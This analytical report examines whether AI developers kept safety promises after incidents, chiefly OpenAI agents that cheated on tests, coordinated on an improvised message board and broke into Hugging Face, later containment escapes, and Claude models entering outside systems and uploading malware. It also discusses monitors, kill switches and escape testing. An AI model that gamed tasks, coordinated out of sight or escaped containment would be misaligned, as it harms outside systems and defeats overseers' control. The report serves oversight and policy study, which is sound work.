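Some later evidence suggests that OpenAI kept two of the promises. Its system card for GPT-5, a safety document from August 2025, included results from sycophancy tests. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is consistent with the 2025 promise to let behaviour block a release, but OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny by then and might have delayed the model anyway.

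### Grok's two failures in eight weeks

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's promises to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers.

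xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. After the May incident, xAI didn't explain how someone had got such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Without that explanation, outsiders can't judge whether the promised checks would have closed the gap.

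On July 8, less than eight weeks after the May incident, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. Four days later, xAI said an update to code outside the model had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. The company said it had removed the old code responsible and rebuilt the system.

The July failure doesn't prove that xAI broke its May promises. A review requirement stops unauthorised changes, but reviewers can still approve a bad one, and xAI didn't describe the July update as unauthorised. The failure's 16-hour duration is harder to reconcile with a round-the-clock team. Either the team didn't exist yet, or it was slow to notice, or it couldn't switch the bot off.

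Only the first promise is easy to check, and xAI kept it by publishing the prompts on GitHub. Anyone can read Grok's standing instructions there, but not the rest of the software around the model.

### Claude's answers got worse twice

Between early August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic found three faults in its infrastructure. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and the third made the system pick lower-quality responses too often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults.

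Anthropic repaired the faults quickly once it understood the causes. On September 12, it recorded a remedy for each fault in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and promised to publish a technical post-mortem the following week. It did so on September 17, with *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

About six months later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained again for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The cause was again three overlapping faults, but this time they were changes to the product, and the underlying model was unaffected. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't look like one problem. Anthropic had fixed all three by April 20, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and it reset all subscribers'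 usage limits.

The 2025 repairs could not have prevented the 2026 faults, which had different causes. Detection was weak in both cases, since customers complained for weeks before Anthropic had an explanation.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's promises after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face are by far the most extensive. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on July 21, it promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". It published the report 36 days later with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

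According to the summary, four patterns in the agents' behaviour were to blame: cheating on tasks, continuing when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI also hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for customers, partly because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In a later test, adding the software and instructions from the customer version made the models over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task.

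Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the internal software service they were using to communicate. Staff opened a security incident, closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The leaders handling the incident didn't know the board existed, so they let the tests resume.

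OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the rebuilt service came online early on July 6 and that agents were back on the internet less than 48 hours later. This was single-loop learning, in which staff quickly fixed the faults they could see but kept assuming that they had a damaged service rather than agents working together to get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

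### OpenAI's 34 fixes

The technical report ends with a plan of 34 numbered fixes. Sorting them by how OpenAI worded each one in August gives this picture:

| Part of the plan | Fixes | In operation | Partly in operation | Under way, planned or open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing research computers | 14 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Monitoring models' reasoning | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Training and testing models | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
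| Responding to incidents | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **34** | **5** | **2** | **27** |

OpenAI listed 21 of the 34 items under "Changes made", but described only five of those as fully working and two as partly working. Two of the 34 are the same promise, a tool for stopping tests across the company. No item has a deadline or a named person responsible for it, so most would not meet Google's rules for action items.

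OpenAI's plan includes more strong actions than most hospital investigations produce, such as isolating models from the internet and running their code on separate virtual computers. OpenAI also wanted several independent barriers, the same principle behind the DHC-3's second lock.

The new alert rule relies more on people. Automated monitors check models' actions and written reasoning, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because doubt leads to a pause, which it did not before the Challenger launch.

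Thirteen of the fixes involve training and testing the models, for example by rewarding an agent for stopping when it recognises that a task is broken. These are hard to grade because the action hierarchy was designed for people. Retraining a model changes every copy of it, so it does more than a training day for hospital staff. But it works only if the model behaves as trained in situations its developers didn't foresee, so a grade of "medium" seems about right.

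OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is a weak test because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at catching that same behaviour. The monitor also relies partly on models' written reasoning, which can be misleading. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company designed its training to limit the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in that reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

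Keeping some of its promises delayed OpenAI's work and required more computing, which suggests that the company took them seriously. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, first published on August 18, OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its safeguards after the break-in. It had also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. Many other research jobs had to wait until staff had moved them to safer systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

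### Who checked OpenAI's account?

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack, and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

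They found more deliberate cheating than the phrase "escaped from a test" suggests. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that within four hours the agents worked out a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. About 1,200 agents used the message board. According to OpenAI, the effort was pointless because its version of the scoring system didn't make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

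OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in, but not the warnings in May or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research computers on July 19. The outside investigation was therefore better suited to explaining what the agents did than why the company was slow to react. Its findings came out on the same day as OpenAI's plan, so the investigators couldn't check whether the fixes were in place.

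METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Retraining would be expensive, but it could test the suspected causes.

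### Another escape after 25 days

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025, nine months before the break-in. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models hid mistakes, looked for login details they weren't supposed to have, and uploaded files to public websites. In one case they turned the same internal service into a message board during training. The AI Incident Database would normally leave out near misses like these.

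OpenAI also set itself deadlines for future disclosures. It would publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, with more time for complex cases involving other companies. Any employee can flag a case, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide not to publish it.

The first test of OpenAI's plan came on September 20, 25 days after it was published, when an agent looking for information during training found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on OpenAI's account, says the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI blocked the route at two independent layers, abandoned the training run and disclosed the incident on September 25, within its new deadline.

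In this incident, a model again got onto the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. In August, OpenAI had said its ban on internet access for high-risk work was already in effect. Either the ban didn't cover this training run or it didn't work, and it is unclear from the public account which.

But the response was far better. In the earlier case, 54 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and the alert that led staff to stop the tests. In September it took minutes. The monitor had not been tuned on the September incident, so this is much better evidence that the monitor works than OpenAI's claim about what it would have caught in July. However, the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

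OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most advanced models. The pause lasted until October 1.

Many security experts told Axios that basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators who studied the Hugging Face break-in think better controls alone won't be enough as agents improve. The September escape gives some support to both views. The gap in the filter was an ordinary security fault, and closing it would have stopped this escape. But the agent looked for a way out even though its training already penalised escapes. Kai Chen of OpenAI's alignment team told Axios that the earlier incidents came from a combination of weak controls and models that had improved faster than expected, which seems the most reasonable explanation.

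### From promises to working controls

OpenAI's later announcements suggest that it finished some of the strong actions within three months. Its October announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes moving the training and testing of its leading models to offline environments. Before resuming, the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways to break out of hardened virtual computers, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

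Those results are uncomfortable, but they make the exercise more convincing, because OpenAI tried to defeat its own fix instead of only checking that staff had carried it out. Each weakness its agents found was a near miss that staff could repair before anyone got hurt. A future model may still find weaknesses that today's strongest model can't.

OpenAI also seems to have delivered the tool it promised for stopping work across the company. Its news page, *Safety*, lists "Control Room", a way to track and stop AI workloads, under November 9. On November 18 the company described its current controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that training now takes place offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It also reports that staff can halt a research job's output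 within 35 seconds of giving the order.

In August OpenAI was relying on people to decide within 30 minutes whether to pause. By November it had automated that decision in the clearest cases, turning a medium-strength action into a strong one. The change took 84 days, only slightly longer than the median for Wikimedia's much smaller post-incident tasks and far less than the years safety boards usually wait for their recommendations to be carried out.

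Another promise is at an earlier stage. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. A full safety case is a structured argument backed by evidence, like those nuclear operators must make. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework. By November it had introduced safety cases, but their value depends on who has the authority to reject them.

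### Anthropic, Meta and Google

北京商报 reports that in July and August 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models had got into real outside systems. A configuration error had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

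Anthropic deserves credit for the search. It took place around the time of OpenAI's disclosure, so Anthropic may well have been learning from a competitor's failure, which is rare, judging by the accident record. The search also found incidents that the victims had missed and nobody could have reported to a database.

In September, after disclosing a fourth case, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been given the impression that they were in a simulation, but Anthropic blamed their behavior as well as the configuration error. It judged that they had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Repairing the network alone would not have corrected that behavior. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

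According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training. In August it had said it didn't need to slow down. Freezing a configuration is a strong action while it lasts, because nobody can introduce a new error, but a company that develops models can't keep it up for long. Moving engineers adds people to work on fixes, but they still have to make them.

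Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September 2026. Four developers had similar failures within a few months. Some of these incidents probably happened before anyone could have learned from OpenAI's, but they all depended on the assumption that a test environment would contain the model. A board that investigated the first case could have sent one recommendation to every developer.

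### Which promises can outsiders confirm?

The table lists the main promises and their status in December 2026. "Immediate" means the company said it had already acted or was acting at once. Promises to publish something have no grade because the hierarchy applies only to safety measures.

| Incident | Promise | Strength | Deadline | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Restore the earlier model | Strong | Immediate | Confirmed | Users had it back within days |
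| GPT-4o, 2025 | Test for sycophancy before release | Medium | None | Confirmed for GPT-5 | OpenAI published results |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Let bad behaviour block a release | Medium | None | Reported | OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, but for different behaviour |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Give hands-on testing more weight | Weak | None | Unknown | Only staff could tell |
| Grok, May 2025 | Publish system prompts | – | Immediate | Confirmed | The prompts are on GitHub |
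| Grok, May 2025 | Prevent prompt changes without review | Strong if software enforces it | None | Unknown | The July failure had a different stated cause |
| Grok, May 2025 | Set up a round-the-clock team | Weak | None | Unknown | The July fault lasted 16 hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Remove the old code and rebuild | Strong | Immediate | Reported | xAI's statement |
| Claude, 2025 | Repair three infrastructure faults | Strong | Immediate | Reported | Anthropic's log; quality fell again in 2026 for other reasons |
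| Claude, 2025 | Publish a post-mortem | – | The following week | Confirmed | It came out in five days |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Repair three product changes | Strong | Immediate | Reported | Anthropic's account |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Publish a technical report | – | "Coming weeks" | Confirmed | It came out in 36 days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Keep research models off the internet | Strong | None | Reported | A model got out in September; OpenAI then moved training offline |
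| Hugging Face, 2026 | Monitor models and alert staff | Medium | None | Reported | Staff had an alert within 18 minutes in September |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Build a tool to stop tests across the company | Strong | None | Reported | OpenAI announced Control Room in November |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Train models to stop safely | Medium | None | Reported | OpenAI says it is adding this to new models |
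| OpenAI's six incidents, 2026 | Disclose simple cases quickly | – | Six business days | Confirmed once | OpenAI disclosed the September escape in five days |
| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Move about 150 engineers to security and reliability | Medium | None | Reported | Press report |
| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Freeze some training environments and pause non-essential training | Strong but temporary | None | Reported | Press report |

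Outsiders can confirm six of the 19 promises. Four were promises to publish something, and outsiders can see the sycophancy tests only because OpenAI published the results. Restoring GPT-4o is the only confirmed fix that users could experience. For ten more promises, the main evidence that the company acted is its own account or a press report.

No promise has the status "not done", but this is weak evidence of follow-through, because a promise can't be late without a deadline or fail without a clear end point. The only firm deadlines for future work were for Anthropic's post-mortem and OpenAI's disclosures, and the companies met both. Developers seem able to keep to a timetable when they set one, so they could reasonably set deadlines for their safety fixes too.

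The table can't provide an acceptance rate for the industry. It covers only companies that published enough for outsiders to follow up, so it leaves out any developer that had an incident and said nothing. It also combines small promises with large ones.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI has already conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. It is less clear whether managers could have foreseen an attack on another company from those signals.

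A court can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify, which the METR and Redwood investigators could not do. The case could reveal who knew about the message board before July and how far OpenAI has got with its 34 fixes. It could also end in a settlement that keeps most of this private.

The lawsuit may make later post-mortems less useful. OpenAI published an unusually frank report about its mistakes, though no law required it to. If California uses those admissions in court, lawyers at other developers will have good reason to cut similar passages from their reports. Air accident investigations are separate from questions of liability, unlike AI developers' investigations of themselves.

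## Which institutions could get AI safety recommendations carried out?

For a recommendation to prevent another accident, someone has to find out what went wrong, write the recommendation, get the recipient's response and check whether the recipient carried it out. AI developers do most of this themselves, and when outsiders help, the developer usually decides what they may see. Six kinds of institution could take over some of these steps.

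| Institution | What it adds | Nearest thing in AI, December 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation board | Independent findings, and the same recommendation to every developer with the same weakness | Two bills in the US | Power to enforce |
| Regulator | Orders that a company must obey | The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Independence from its own earlier decisions |
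| Public register with a duty to respond | A dated answer to each recommendation, which anyone can read | None | Its own investigators |
| Embedded assessors | Staff-like access to models, records and people | METR at Anthropic, and four organisations at OpenAI | Authority over the developer |
| Industry sharing body | Early warnings to competitors | The Frontier Model Forum | A way to show the public who acted |
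| Insurers and courts | A cost for leaving a known hazard in place | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Speed and technical knowledge |

These institutions would work best together. A board could find the causes of incidents, a register would show who had not responded to the board's recommendations, and a regulator could act on the most important refusals. Embedded assessors could check the fixes, but they currently need the developer's permission to be on site.

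### Proposed boards and regulators

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. One of the two American bills from autumn 2026 would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks, and the other would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents. The first body could have investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not GPT-4o's flattery, which involved no hacking.

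Either body would need a basis in law, so that an administration could not remove all its members as easily as one did at the Cyber Safety Review Board. A statute would not guarantee that the seats are filled, as vacancies at the Chemical Safety Board show. The body would also need the power to demand logs and interview staff.

A regulator can order changes that an investigation board can only recommend. The European Commission can already require changes to a general-purpose model, and Governor Newsom wants California to be able to shut down a dangerous one. But a regulator may be slow to find fault with rules it wrote. The accident record therefore supports having both, and requiring the regulator to respond to the board's recommendations.

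A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Evaluators could ask at each assessment what had happened to their earlier recommendations, though they would still be hired by the developer they were assessing.

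### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Britain will seek support for it in 2027 as president of the G20, whose members include the United States and China.

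Disclosure would help outsiders learn about incidents, and independent checks could show whether a developer had fixed the cause. Their effect will depend on who does the checking and whether developers have to respond to recommendations. Aviation's Annex 13, which gives states 90 days to reply to safety recommendations, would be a useful model for requiring a response.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Agreeing on principles first could avoid conflicting national rules. But Britain may find it harder to persuade other countries to adopt a duty to respond to safety recommendations if it has not tried one itself.

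### Competitors, insurers and courts

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Members of such a body can warn each other within days, without waiting for an investigation. But sharing is voluntary, and because it is also private, outsiders can't tell whether a warning led to a fix.

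Competitors could also test one another's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to do so, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. They have the expertise and computing power, but each might gain sales if its findings embarrassed the other.

An insurer could charge a developer more, or refuse to cover it, until the developer carried out a recommendation. This works best when the insurer can base its prices on long records of past losses, which don't yet exist for AI. A very rich company may also choose to go without insurance. Courts can force a company to produce evidence and pay damages, but a case may take years and usually concerns one company's past conduct.

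### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested an AI model only shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The paper also points out that many risks depend on the company as well as the model. For example, an evaluator needs to know whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms.

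In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of embedded assessors lasting, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The assessors would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

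Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

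A report can still be informative when the companies it covers have the right to redact it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot that began in February 2026 and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

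Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The details below come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
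| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication as work proceeds |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring too | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
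| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, and a public report on released models only |

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has editorial control over its report and may say if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. But Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the July break-in shows that a model can do harm during testing.

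The rules on how Apollo Research talks to OpenAI staff are the ones that differ most from those of an accident investigation, which protects witnesses. Employees may know things their managers would rather not confirm, but Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal. When an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo Research, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

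Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. So OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, though it has done more than any law required.

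Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI to respond to the assessors' findings. Under the terms, the complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. This is better than sending a report to the managers whose work it criticises, but the committee has no deadline for a reply, and the public may never learn what it decided. There is also no sign that Anthropic's arrangement with METR requires Anthropic to respond.

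### A test case: Anthropic's August risk report

METR's dispute with Anthropic over a risk report gives an early idea of what good access can achieve. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks its models posed from February to July. It rated the risk from automated research, in which AI develops AI, as "low", but less confidently than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

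The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was compatible with that number, but few readers would have guessed that it was so close to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

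METR published its criticism, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on November 5, 83 days after Anthropic's report came out. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, which the report had not acknowledged.

METR published its own estimate of the speed-up on the same day. Its staff had held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, but had not tried the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

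Readers could not check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

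Anthropic did respond, but it chose how and when. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redactions made its work harder to check. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's criticism may have prompted the statement, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it other reasons to disclose risks.

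In an earlier review in May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed response options, and evidence that would give earlier warning of progress, but nobody tracks whether these recommendations are carried out.

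The private version of the August report contained at least one early indicator, so Anthropic may have followed part of this advice. It is unclear whether Anthropic improved the surveys. It had been willing to answer questions during a review, more than two dozen in one case, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A register would also have required it to state what it was doing about each recommendation.

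The case is an encouraging sign of METR's independence, since METR publicly contradicted a company that had given it unusual access. It is weaker evidence that companies would carry out safety fixes, because METR mainly asked Anthropic to describe a risk more accurately, which is much easier than rebuilding a test environment.

### Secrecy and legal liability

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff might take information to competitors. Possible precautions included having employees watch the assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two developers at the same time. However, some information may be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk.

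This overlap is smaller for most incident recommendations than for estimates of research speed. A developer can say it will put a second barrier around its tests without revealing how it trains a model. A public register could therefore show the hazard, the developer's reply and the status of each recommendation without the technical details.

Cotra (2026) argues more broadly for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so auditors working in private don't yet have a reliable standard to apply. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers can't improve the methods. This is a good reason to keep redactions narrow, even when the evaluator is trustworthy.

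Company lawyers may object that accepting a recommendation amounts to admitting that the product was dangerous. US law deals with part of this problem in transport by barring NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Lawmakers could protect an AI board's reports, and developers' replies to it, in the same way. Victims could still sue and prove the facts with other evidence. The protection should not cover a developer that ignores a recommendation and then has the same accident.

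### Capture and scarce expertise

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if its staff had to be as independent as financial auditors. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

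METR reduces one conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. But none of these measures changes who chooses the assessors. A board could choose them instead and pay them from a levy on developers, and a developer that wanted to remove an assessor could be required to give its reasons publicly. METR's criticism of the August report is evidence against the strongest version of Gyges' claim, but one critical review doesn't show what METR would do if its access were at risk.

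Stricter independence rules would make it harder to find qualified people, but the number needed may be manageable. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or 27.5 staff-weeks. Ten such investigations a year would take 275 staff-weeks, or about six people working 46 weeks each. A real board would need more people, because it would also have to prepare for incidents, follow up on recommendations and do work that Anthropic's staff did for METR. The main difficulty is probably recruiting a few dozen people whom AI companies also want to hire.

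### Box-ticking and speed

A register could encourage developers to collect "closed" labels instead of reducing risks. Cotra's warning about unsettled methods also applies, because a developer may train a model to do well on whatever test the board uses. The best protection is to require evidence of the outcome. For example, an assessor learns more about whether a test environment is secure by trying to break out of it than by reading a policy in which the developer claims it is.

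The last objection is that AI changes too quickly for this process. A 90-day reply period could cover much of the time a model is in use, and METR's review of the August report took almost that long. Accident boards already issue urgent recommendations before they finish an investigation, as the NTSB did for the DHC-3. An AI board could do the same and demand a reply within days when a hazard was still present. It could also direct recommendations at practices that outlast a single model, such as how a company connects its test computers.

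### One register entry from start to finish

The register entry below uses the NTSB's status codes, but its developer, dates and results are invented. In it, an AI investigation board issues a recommendation after a configuration error let a model attack a real company during a test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | AI-27-4 |
| Recommendation | Ensure that no single fault can let a model in a cyberattack test reach a computer outside the test environment |
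| Recipient | The developer's chief executive, who must name a manager responsible for the work |
| Issued | March 1, 2027, with a reply due by March 31 |
| First reply, March 29 | The developer has suspended tests with only one barrier and will have two around every test by August 28. It wants an exemption for tests that use live websites |
| Board's assessment, April 9 | Open, unacceptable response: the exemption would leave one barrier around tests that are already connected to the internet |
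| Second reply, April 30 | The developer will use stored copies of websites and drops the exemption |
| Board's assessment, May 7 | Open, acceptable response |
| Evidence for closure | A full list of test environments, an assessor's inspection of both barriers, and 300 escape attempts by the developer's strongest model with each barrier switched off in turn |
| Closed, September 15 | Closed, acceptable action: both barriers were in place, and no attempt succeeded |
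| Next check | September 2028 |

The recommendation sets an outcome and lets the developer choose the means, but it is specific enough for the board to reject the exemption. The public can read every field, but the board withholds the network details and the methods the model tried.

For safety, the assessor runs the escape attempts on a copy of the environment with no physical connection to the internet. A decoy computer stands in for the outside world, and any contact with it counts as an escape. If the true escape rate with one barrier off were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 independent attempts would be

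0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent.

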